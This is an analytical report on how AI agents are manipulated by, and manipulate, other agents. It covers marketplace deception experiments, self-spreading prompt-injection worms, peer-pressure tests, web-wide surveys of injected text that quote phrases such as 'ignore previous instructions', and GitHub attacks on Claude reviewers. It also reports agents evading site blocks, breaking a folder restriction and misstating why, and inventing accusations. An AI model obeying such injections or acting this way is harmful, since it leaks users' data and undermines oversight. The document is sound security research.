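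A publisher can also respond to a rival by writing a better page or copying the rival's. Researchers who study competitive search run contests to see which happens. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) uses records of contests in which students competed for bonus marks alongside software agents, with five participants per topic. Each student received a document and rewrote it over several rounds to raise its ranking. The students saw the ranking after each round, but not the formula used to produce it.

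*White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite every document ranked below the top one. One version of the prompt included the results of two or three earlier rounds.

In *CSP* (2025), language models competed for the top ranking in 30 games of 30 rounds each. The ranker, E5, turns each text into a list of numbers and scores a document by how closely its list matches the query's. The agents tended to copy the winner, as the theory predicted for publishers who do not know the ranking formula. Agents running on Gemma, an open model from Google, copied more than those running on Meta's Llama, and their documents became similar sooner. The quality of the documents fell slightly over the rounds.

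*RLRF* (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, using the ranker's feedback as the reward. When several of these agents competed, their documents grew more alike from round to round.

In all of these contests, people told the agents to win and let them choose the wording. Nobody told them to deceive. The reported measures cover rank, similarity and quality, but not whether the documents became less true. The contests are therefore evidence of copying, not manipulation. Even so, copying makes agreement between pages a weaker sign that a claim is true.

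### Buyers and sellers in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which both customers and businesses use agents. Each customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanges messages with several businesses' agents and pays one of the businesses.

The researchers compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation:

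- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings that nearby rivals could cause food poisoning
- a planted order to choose this business
- a fake emergency notice claiming that the authorities had closed or were investigating the rivals.

The researchers, not the seller agents, designed the manipulative texts and put them in the descriptions of the businesses the agents worked for.

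Bansal and colleagues measured how many payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three. The texts had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyers, the business usually received fewer than one payment on average, although Gemini's average was 1.6 for the fake emergency in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, often sending every payment to the manipulator in response to planted instructions. The two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews.

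Answering first helped sellers more reliably than lying did. Buyer agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

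Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced the total benefit to customers, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that more options led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. An author who floods a market with pages could therefore harm customers even if every page is honest.

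The agents in this market did not learn from earlier sales, so sellers could not switch to a new manipulation after one failed. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested a far wider range of manipulations by having a model write roughly 30,000 bargaining ploys based on about 2,500 Wikipedia articles. For example, the model used an article on the mathematics of neural networks to write a claim that the buyer's payment algorithm could not go above $3 a bean.

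A buyer agent then used the ploys on a seller agent with ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer valued it at $8, so both gained at any price in between. When GPT-5.1 played both sides 1,000 times without the ploys, it always agreed on a price in that range. With the ploys, the seller made a loss in 0.5% of the negotiations when it ran on GPT-5.1, 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B.

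Huang and colleagues write that the ploys "consistently compromised" even frontier models, but "consistently" is a poor description of one loss in 200. They do not report a rate for each ploy, so a few could still work nearly every time despite the low average. Someone writing ploys could find those by testing in private.

In this experiment, the buyer agent manipulated the seller only because the researchers told it to. They also supplied each tactic, and the buyer had to work it into the conversation.

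### How a message gets an agent to pass it on

A message can also spread from agent to agent with no further work by its author. This takes four steps:

1. An agent reads the message in an email, a post or a shared file, and the message joins its context window.
2. The agent follows the first part of the message, which might ask it to send private data to the attacker.
3. The agent follows the second part, which asks it to put the same message where other agents will read it.
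4. Another agent reads the copy, and the process starts again.

Whether the message keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each affected agent affects. Suppose every affected agent sends the message to five others. If each recipient has a 10% chance of following it, one affected agent leads to 0.5 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about two agents in total. If the chance is 30%, the average is 1.5, and the message will tend to spread until no agents are left to affect or something stops it. A model that resists most attempts can therefore stop an outbreak without resisting all of them.

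In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested an email assistant that passed on instructions planted in an email it had read. Two demonstrations in 2024 also used agents to spread messages that people had written. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, spread through email assistants that store old messages and draw on them when they write replies. Prompt Infection spread instructions among agents that were cooperating on a task.

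*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that also survives a restart. It targets agents whose software loads a configuration file into the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, at the start of each session. The message first gets the agent to copy it into the start-up section of that file. After the next restart, the message is part of the agent's own instructions, so it is no longer labelled as outside content. The agent then carries out the message's instructions with all of its tools, reads the message from the file and sends it to other agents. In one version, the message spreads as an add-on that each affected agent recommends to newcomers in a shared chat.

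Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a test on newer models. The company had an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, acted for individual people. They could post on a forum, message each other, trade and send money. The researchers sent one agent a message that looked like a relay game, with instructions to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions to it.

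All six agents in the test group complied. If each had a 50% chance of complying, all six would have done so less than 2% of the time. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' users paid for. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but the number in the original account is six.

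Each agent chose the next recipient, but none of them chose the goal or wrote the message. Agents can also get stuck in a loop without passing on an attacker's message. In a relay experiment by Bau Lab (2026), a non-owner told two agents running on Kimi K2.5 to reply to each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going.

### What agents add to a message

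In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly message and turned the request into a questionnaire, rather than simply forwarding it. Over five messages, the second agent gave away its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed these on to the attacker.

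The first agent wrote the manipulative text itself, perhaps more convincingly than the attacker would have. The second agent therefore never received a copy of the attacker's message, and a filter that checked for copies would have found nothing. But the first agent was following an instruction, and Microsoft Research reports no evidence that the agent had any aim beyond completing a task that looked helpful.

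To spread a false accusation, the attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote the post and add invented support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Several agents made up details, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent's comment calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

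This case comes closest to agents writing misleading content for each other unprompted, but Microsoft Research does not separate details invented by nudged agents from those invented by agents that joined in on their own. Language models also make things up when they have nobody to persuade, so an invented detail is weak evidence of intent to mislead.

On the same platform, a post by one agent seems to have made other agents more careful. After the attacks had set off a discussion, the agent wrote a privacy manifesto without being told to, and it became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. There was no comparison group without the manifesto, so the agents might have become more careful anyway.

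### Influence without commands

Agents may also be influenced by what other agents appear to believe or do. In a fourth Microsoft test, the attacker controlled three agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted each victim about an invented audit, and each said the other two could confirm it. Some victims refused, one replying that "a chorus is not a credential", but many checked with the other agents and then handed over the private information requested.

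In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which the tested agent's teammates made no request of it. The agent worked in a simulated finance team and had to write a report that required a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. People had scripted all the updates, so no agent chose to manipulate the one being tested.

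In some runs, teammates argued for breaking the rule. In others, they agreed to follow it but later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reason and didn't suggest that anyone else do the same.

| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| First | No intervention | 33% |
| First | Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
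| First | Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% |
| First | Asked for the return of a favour | 17% |
| First | One teammate changed course | 48% |
| Main | None changed course | 44% |
| Main | Four changed course | 74% |
| Main | Eight changed course | 98% |

Only rows from the same series are comparable, because the two series had different baselines. Laurmaa had also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so the rate could rise or fall substantially. An agent that almost never broke the rule at baseline might have changed much less.

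Laurmaa suggests that a change of course looks like new information, while an argument looks like pressure. The first series gives this some support, since violations fell even though the insistent teammates also claimed that several of them had already read the file. The main series has another possible explanation. Each teammate who changed course also left one fewer example of somebody following the rule, and the design does not separate the two effects. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on human conformity, which Laurmaa cites, people conformed less when someone else also disagreed with the majority.

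In more than 400 violations after at least one teammate had changed course, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason. It gave no reason about 90% of the time, and otherwise cited an unverified message that the restriction had ended. Someone who read only the agent's own log would probably miss the teammates' influence.

This is one company's test of one unnamed model in one scenario, and the article ends by promoting a Check Point product that blocks such actions. Another group needs to repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures. If the result holds, an attacker could use the same method in any comment thread that agents read, by posting from eight accounts that each report a change of mind.

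The effect may not need an attacker. In a follow-up, Laurmaa replaced the scripted updates with messages from agents that had actually opened the folder and were reporting what they had done. These reports increased the next agent's likelihood of opening it as much as the scripted updates had.

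## Surveys of the public web

Researchers planted most of the text in the experiments so far, so those experiments don't show whether anyone else does it. Surveys of real websites have found thousands of examples of text that someone put there for AI systems to read. Most are crude, and many come from site owners who want to keep AI systems away.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues took the injections for their tests of page formats from their own search of the web. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is the part of a web address that names the server, so a large site may have several.)

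One survey searched the public web for 3,963 phrases that could indicate an injection. These included phrases from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and variants of them, such as "ignore previous commands". The search produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles that only discuss prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 matches were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

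The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines directly, so they can find servers that no web page links to. This added 3,312 instances, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additions don't show how common injections are, because the team searched these services only for pages containing the phrases.

Reviewers labelled matches in groups when the surrounding code was similar. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without individual review, reasoning that the matched phrases were very unlikely to have an ordinary use there. Headers accounted for 7,887 of the instances, or about half.

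### Far fewer authors than instances

Khodayari and colleagues reduced the 15,387 instances to 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the instances. The most common template is an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. It appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

Another template, a request for one fixed string over and over, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. A header called X-LLM is sent by 1,017 hosts, and the page counts also match almost exactly. The template and the header are probably the same thing, perhaps one header that a hosting company or the owner of many servers added to all of them. If so, one company or owner is responsible for about half of the affected hosts.

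Other templates repeat within one site, because a line in a site's header or page layout appears on every page. Five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each. These five account for 4,274 instances, or 28% of the total, from at most six hosts.

Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl, contributors (such as people posting job adverts) for 17.6%, and commenters for 1.8%. Commenters accounted for only 220 instances, across 81 hosts, but MUZZLE's best spots for placing attacks were comments and replies, and Zhang and colleagues also relied on text that any user can post. This small group is therefore probably the most important one to watch for serious attacks.

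Much of the injected text is old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. They found an injection in 66% of the copies they could retrieve from a year earlier and in 93% of those from three months earlier. This sample can't show how quickly injections disappear, because it includes only pages that still had one in October 2025. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, 34% of the injections in ordinary page text were gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

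### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by purpose. An instance can have more than one purpose, so the counts below add up to more than the total of 15,387 instances.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
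| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a code word in your response |
| No clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give a positive review only |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 | Reveal your system prompt |

The study classes disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot detection as defensive. But many hosts do both. Since the study covers 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must have instances in both of the first two rows. One notice tells the reader to return random numbers and then claims that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. A site owner who is angry about scraping has a reason to ask for useless output, so the defensive share is probably larger than the labels suggest.

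Requests that could seriously harm an agent's user are uncommon. There are 157 instances of commands, such as to delete files or database tables, and many of them look like jokes. Another 48 instances promote a job candidate. All 542 attempts to make an AI system cite a page came from two hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of the instances tell the model to abandon its current task, and conclude that the instances rely on blunt orders rather than subtle persuasion. But "ignore previous instructions" and its variants made up a large part of the search phrases, so the search was unlikely to find anything else. The 99% figure therefore reflects the choice of phrases as much as the content of the web.

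### Where the text was

About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers do not display. These were headers, structured data (descriptions of a page written for search engines), code comments and other metadata. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages, they judged 2,703 of the instances invisible to a person and 236 visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load.

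The most common way to hide text was to make it close in colour to its background, followed by covering it with something else. The colour test counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, so some of this text may only have been hard to read.

Text that people can't see also isn't necessarily deceptive. Headers carry messages between programs, so they are a natural place for a site owner to address a crawler. White text on a white background in a job application is more suspicious.

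### How often models obeyed

The page-format tests by Khodayari and colleagues, in which models obeyed most often on plain text (3.9%), came to 5,200 runs: 100 injections in four formats on 13 models. The size of the model mattered as well:

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
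| Large (at least 70 billion) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed, of unknown size | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

On plain text, the small models followed the instructions 8% of the time, and the other groups did so between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. A developer who saves money by converting pages to plain text and using a cheap model therefore gets the worst combination in the study.

In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German or returning the requested output along with a warning about the page.

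The researchers drew their 100 injections from a list that included each distinct wording once, so a wording found on a single page was as likely to be selected as one found on hundreds. The 3.9% is therefore an average over wordings, whereas an agent browsing the real web would encounter a few common wordings repeatedly. The models also only wrote summaries, so the rates may differ for agents with tools.

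### Two more scans of Common Crawl

Google searched several editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate the number would triple in a year. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google did not estimate how common injections are overall, so readers can't tell whether the increase was ten injections or ten thousand. A single operator could cause a large increase by adding an injection to every page of a large site.

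Google also describes an overwhelming number of false alarms, many of them in research papers. Among the remaining cases, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the company mostly found individual site authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to work.

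A third scan, reported in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), covered only headers. Andrews, who works for Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents, searched 217,097,223 responses, 10% of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, for headers written for AI systems. She found them on 7,959 sites, but on 7,271 of these sites the headers only pointed AI systems to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, which is a guide to the site for AI systems.

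Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* mentions a header meant to make the AI answer "meow". A week later, Signals Corps announced a similar scan of llms.txt files from 113,457 sites, two of which contained injection attempts.

Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code on her own headers. The models found the headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, but did not act on them by default. When the user's prompt asked them to follow the site's instructions, they complied in 7 of 9 runs. They were partly obeying the user in those runs, but people do give agents such prompts, for instance when asking one to install software by following the instructions on the software's website.

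### What threat hunters found

Security companies also search for attacks in the data their products and monitoring collect. They look for the worst cases, so their findings are more alarming and less representative than those of the crawls.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advert for "military glasses" in December 2025. The page had a fake discount, fake comments and a hidden prompt for AI systems that review adverts. The prompt claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advert, and repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, calls the advert the first reported case of its kind. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a prompt has fooled a working ad-review system.

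Unit 42 found 22 techniques for building such prompts. It ranks attacks from low to critical severity by what the attacker intended, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. An order to wipe a database therefore counts as critical even if no model would obey it, while an order to repeat a word such as "cabbage" thousands of times counts as low. Khodayari and colleagues also found a request to print "cabbage" five million times.

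Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company verified after its monitoring flagged phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists several of them:

- a PayPal link with a fixed amount of $5,000 and step-by-step instructions for paying it
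- a command to delete files, which would need an agent with access to the user's command line
- a demand for a secret API key
- an instruction to credit a named consultant and suggest that the user hire him
- a false claim that the copyright owner had forbidden the AI to answer questions about the page.

Forcepoint's researcher argues that the PayPal case is a working attack rather than a test because it gives an exact amount and steps. Those details suggest that whoever wrote it wanted the money, but they don't show that any agent paid. The page that demands an API key may be a puzzle, since its text also includes an instruction not to "spit out the flag", and players in hacking competitions call the secret they are looking for a flag.

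Zscaler, another security company, reported two sites that sought a payment from AI agents. Four of the 26 models it tested made the payment. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious page alone because it shows that some models would follow the page's instructions, but it does not show that a real user lost money.

Threat hunters also found a file called AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder. Coding agents look for instructions in files with this name, so an agent could mistake a planted one for the developer's instructions. But the file can only influence an agent that opens it, and its presence in the folder doesn't show that any agent did.

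### Why the counts differ

| Survey | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus Censys and Shodan | Known injection phrases anywhere in a response | 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | Injections it judged malicious | A 32% rise in three months |
| Andrews | Headers in a tenth of one Common Crawl edition | Headers written for AI systems | 7,959 sites, 30 of them with injection attempts |
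| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | Ways of building an injection | 22 techniques |
| Forcepoint | Its own monitoring data | Cases it had verified | 10 cases |

Survey results depend most on the definition used. In Andrews' data, 265 times as many sites address AI systems in a header as try to inject an instruction, and a headline could accurately report either count.

Survey results also depend on whether instances or hosts are counted. Khodayari and colleagues found an average of 42 instances per host in Common Crawl alone. Adding Censys and Shodan raised the number of instances by only 27% but multiplied the number of hosts by seven, because these services found many servers with one instance each.

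The counts are much closer when the surveys use the same source and similar definitions. Khodayari and colleagues found 179 hosts in Common Crawl whose operators had added injections, in headers or elsewhere. Andrews' sample was 18% as large, which would proportionally give 32 sites, and she found 30. The close match is partly luck, because the number of sites doesn't grow in step with the number of pages, and the 179 include sites that did not use headers. But it suggests that the two surveys describe roughly the same small group of site owners.

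### Text that defenders aim at agents

Some of the defensive text is a plain request, such as a notice not to train on a page, and some is a trap. One job advert in Khodayari and colleagues' collection includes instructions for AI assistants to begin an application with "I AM A BOT" or to use the phrase "aligns perfectly", with a note for humans to ignore them. An employer can then search the applications for either phrase.

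A honeypot (a decoy that records whoever interacts with it) can gather more information. One in the collection contains instructions to request a certain page and include the reader's model name and the sum of 9,728 and 57,948. An ordinary crawler might follow a link but wouldn't do the addition, so a correct sum is good evidence that a language model read the page. The model name is less reliable because models can misidentify themselves.

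These traps work only on agents that obey instructions in web pages. As models get better at ignoring such instructions, the traps will catch fewer bots, and the bots they miss will be the more capable ones. The traps can also harm legitimate users. For example, someone with a disability who uses an agent to fill in a form could miss out on a job because of the "I AM A BOT" trap.

Other defenders try to stop agents or warn them. Andrews found two sites that put strings named after Anthropic's test triggers in headers such as "X-AI-Makes-Us-Dumber". Unit 42's own article opens with a directive for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A loose enough search would count that directive as another injection.

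AgentPwn, a research honeypot run by a project called OpenA2A, is harder to tell apart from an attack. According to IlSoftware.it, a header on the site is worded as part of a security check and suggests that the agent run a command to fix problems in its configuration. The command downloads and runs a legitimate tool that reports exposed passwords and weak settings but does not automatically fix them. The header therefore uses a misleading promise to get the agent to run outside software.

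The most closely targeted example comes from October 2026. A loose group of researchers called the Swarmchasers had been tracking a fleet of AI agents on Tencent's cloud that kept trying to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The tasks were dull, and TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* gives the example of finding out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. Amap blocked many of the requests, and the agents looked for ways around the blocks.

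The researchers published a first account on 4 October. They then saw an agent use "fleet", their own term for the group, and concluded that the agents were reading their report. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, the researchers added text that human readers could not see. They used it to point agents to an inbox where the agents could ask for help with fetching data, and to ask the agents which model they were, what their task was and who operated them.

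The offer was partly false. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the hidden text suggested the service had already helped other agents and could connect them with an assistant able to control a computer. The researchers actually answered the messages themselves through an intermediary. The text combined a content attack with questions, and it offered these agents what they had been failing to get.

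Messages began to arrive on 7 October. One agent said it was checking map information but declined to say more about its system, citing security concerns. Another thanked the researchers after confirming that six location labels matched its own results. The researchers traced all 17 inboxes they inspected to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, which is good evidence that the text reached its intended readers.

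Several agents said they were Claude, but the researchers studied their writing and thought this unlikely. They thought it more likely that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. Tencent later acknowledged that agents it was using to evaluate third-party models had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", but did not name the models.

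The author, target and effect are all known in this case, unlike in nearly everything in the crawls. People wrote the content for one fleet of agents, and agents from that fleet replied. The success rate can't be calculated from the inbox, because it recorded only the agents that wrote in. The replies also show that getting an agent to answer a question doesn't guarantee a true answer.

### Whether a model wrote any of it

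None of these surveys identifies a page that an AI agent wrote and published by itself, but some findings hint at automation. Forcepoint, as quoted by Help Net Security, thinks shared templates across several domains suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 1,463 pages across two hosts contain the same templated request for a story, with only the topic changed.

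Simpler explanations fit these hints at least as well. A short script can insert a new topic into a fixed sentence, and people copy well-known prompts from each other. A language model asked to write a thousand injections would probably have varied the wording more. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their data, and Google's impression was that individuals were behind the injections.

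The age of the text is also evidence against an AI author that learns from how agents respond, since such an author would revise a page when agents ignored it. On most of the pages in the Common Crawl sample that had an archived copy, some injection had been present for at least a year, and Khodayari and colleagues describe most of the prompts as static strings.

This argument applies only to the text that the surveys found. The surveys searched for stock phrases, which a model that tested its drafts would soon learn to avoid, because filters look for the same phrases. Model-written text is more likely to be among the 144 templates that appear only once, but a person who makes up a joke also produces such a template. Telling a model's text from a person's would take evidence from outside the page, such as server logs, drafts or a record of the model's activity.

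### What the surveys miss

Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl would not capture an injection that a site serves only to particular agents. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* (2025) suggests using crawlers built to detect cloaking, or decoy agents that report any injection they find.

Common Crawl may capture some cloaked pages. Andrews found 139 sites with a header that recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site that treats all AI bots alike would have shown the crawler the same text as other AI bots. But a site that targets browser agents, or one company's agent, would have no reason to show the crawler that text.

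Content attacks are a bigger gap in these surveys because they contain no telltale phrase to search for. For example, if a shop understates how loud its coffee grinder is, a survey would have to measure the grinder's noise to detect it. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for explicit injections in text. They may also have missed injections in languages other than English, in disguised wording or in images.

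Page counts are also a poor guide to what agents read. Khodayari and colleagues found that injection was less common among the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million. An agent that opens the top few search results may rarely reach those lower-ranked sites. But job-listing and shopping sites, which people do send agents to, had elevated rates even among popular domains.

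Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, and Google left social media for a separate study. Agents that answer customers, read a user's feed or handle email do much of their work in such places, which these surveys don't cover.

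## Incidents in which agents wrote for other agents

Incident investigators often have evidence about authorship that the surveys lacked, such as account histories, server logs or the agents' own records. In 2026, they found agents, or accounts claiming to be agents, writing to other agents on GitHub, on public wikis and inside OpenAI's systems.

Much of this writing was not an attack. In an attack, the writer tries to divert the reading agent from its own task to the writer's goal. In cooperation, both agents share a goal and the text helps the reader achieve it, even if the people who run the agents would object. An agent can also influence another by accident, through text it left for a different purpose.

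### An account that attacked AI reviewers

GitHub is a website where programmers share code. Outsiders can propose a change to a project (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). Many projects run automated jobs on these submissions, and some of these jobs now use a language model.

In late February and early March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked several projects on the site. Sharma (2026) describes the campaign in *hackerbot-claw*, written for the security company StepSecurity. Most of the attacks exploited ordinary flaws in the automated jobs and involved no AI reader. In one of these, the account stole a credential that gave it control of the whole Trivy project, a widely used security scanner.

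Four of the account's texts were written for language models. Two went to a Claude-based code reviewer at a project called ambient-code. The other two went to a Claude-based job that sorts incoming issues at Datadog, a monitoring software company. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reproduces these two texts in full.

| Where the text was | What the model was supposed to do | What Claude did |
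|---|---|---|
| ambient-code, first pull request | Add a line to the README file, save the change to the project, and post a comment approving the pull request | Refused and posted a warning |
| ambient-code, second pull request | Add banners and save them to the project, with the request worded as review guidelines | Refused and posted a warning |
| Datadog, one issue | Label every open issue as reviewed by hackerbot-claw and write a story about the account | Ignored the request and sorted the issue |
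| Datadog, another issue | Add hackerbot-claw to the list of the code's owners and write a story about the account | Ignored the request and sorted the issue |

The attack on ambient-code used CLAUDE.md, the file that holds a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. The account's first pull request replaced 109 lines of real documentation there with its own instructions, written in a friendly, casual tone. The review job then downloaded the proposed version of the project and instructed Claude to read CLAUDE.md, so Claude received the attacker's text as instructions from the project it was working for. Very few web pages could occupy such a favourable position in an agent's context window.

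Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts anyway. In its first review, it pointed out that if the project accepted the change, every later Claude Code session there would load the planted instructions. The job's settings also limited Claude to reading and commenting, so it could not have changed any files. Sharma counts this as a second layer of defence, but the settings would not have stopped Claude from posting the false approval, because they allowed it to comment.

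The Datadog texts are the clearest example so far of an attacker fitting text to one AI deployment. The attacker named parts of the job's prompt, such as a "plain text" warning and an "analysis protocol", and ordered the model to ignore them, which would make little sense to any other agent. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that the attacker knew some of the defensive instructions they had written.

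The attacker was less skilled at persuasion. The Datadog texts were blunt orders such as "You MUST follow these instructions exactly". In Korgul and colleagues' benchmark, plain orders to ignore earlier instructions did worse than most other tricks. One request was also useless because the name the model was supposed to add to the list of owners did not belong to a valid GitHub user.

The attacker showed slight signs of adapting. The second pull request at ambient-code was subtler than the first, and the second issue at Datadog came about 14 minutes after the first. But neither company's account suggests that the attacker tested drafts on a copy of the target, as MUZZLE and GPT-Red did.

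Four failures are also weak evidence that such an attack can't work, because an attacker with a modest chance of success would probably fail four times in a row. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.24% chance of success, and four would have about a 1% chance of at least one success. An attacker would need roughly 280 attempts for an even chance. The figures could be higher or lower for a different Claude model and a different kind of job.

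### Whether a person directed hackerbot-claw

The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" that loaded an index of 47 vulnerability patterns, scanned projects for them, checked what it found and posted exploits. If the profile is accurate, a Claude model wrote text to manipulate other Claude models.

Sharma accepts the description and writes that "this wasn't a human attacker working weekends". On one project, the account made six attempts in 18 hours, and the last two worked. This is consistent with an agent running in a loop, reading error messages and trying again.

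A stubborn person, rather than an AI agent, could have run the account. Hamsen and colleagues counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments between 27 February and 2 March. One person could easily manage those 26 actions in four days, especially with a model to write the code. The account's profile is weak evidence that it was an AI, because anyone can write a profile, and a human hacker might claim to be an AI for publicity or as a joke. The account also asked for donations in cryptocurrency, so somebody presumably hoped to collect them.

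Datadog's article is less consistent than StepSecurity's in calling the attacker an AI agent. Its title and conclusion do so, but a caption says the account "claimed to be" one, and another passage refers to "the attacker (or the AI model embodying it)". Neither company describes evidence from the attacker's side, such as a record of the model's activity or the prompts it received. StepSecurity also has a commercial interest in the story, since its article repeatedly promotes its product for blocking such attacks.

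A person probably built the agent, gave it the general aim of breaking into projects and let it run. How much that person did afterwards is unknown. The four texts count as agent-authored only if the agent chose its targets and posted the texts without anyone's approval.

### Authorship on Moltbook

The same uncertainty applies to all of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and that Meta bought in March. Its accounts are supposed to belong to agents, so a manipulative post there at least has an obvious audience of other agents.

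It is not obvious who writes the posts on Moltbook. Gizmodo reports that an agent can join only if its user signs it up, and calls the idea that agents act autonomously on the site "perhaps a bit overstated". Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, told The Verge that agents use the site through its API (an interface for programs) rather than viewing its pages as people do. An API request does not show whether a model or a person wrote its text. Even when a model wrote it, the model's user may have told it what to post or given it a character to play.

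A count of manipulative posts on the site doesn't show how often agents decide to manipulate others. A post that urges other agents to buy a cryptocurrency, for example, could come from an agent that had the idea itself, an agent whose owner holds the currency, or the owner writing it directly. All three posts would look the same, but only the first would be the agent's own decision. Gizmodo notes that many agents post about consciousness and seem to be "performing autonomy", which is another reason not to judge their independence by what they write.

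### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

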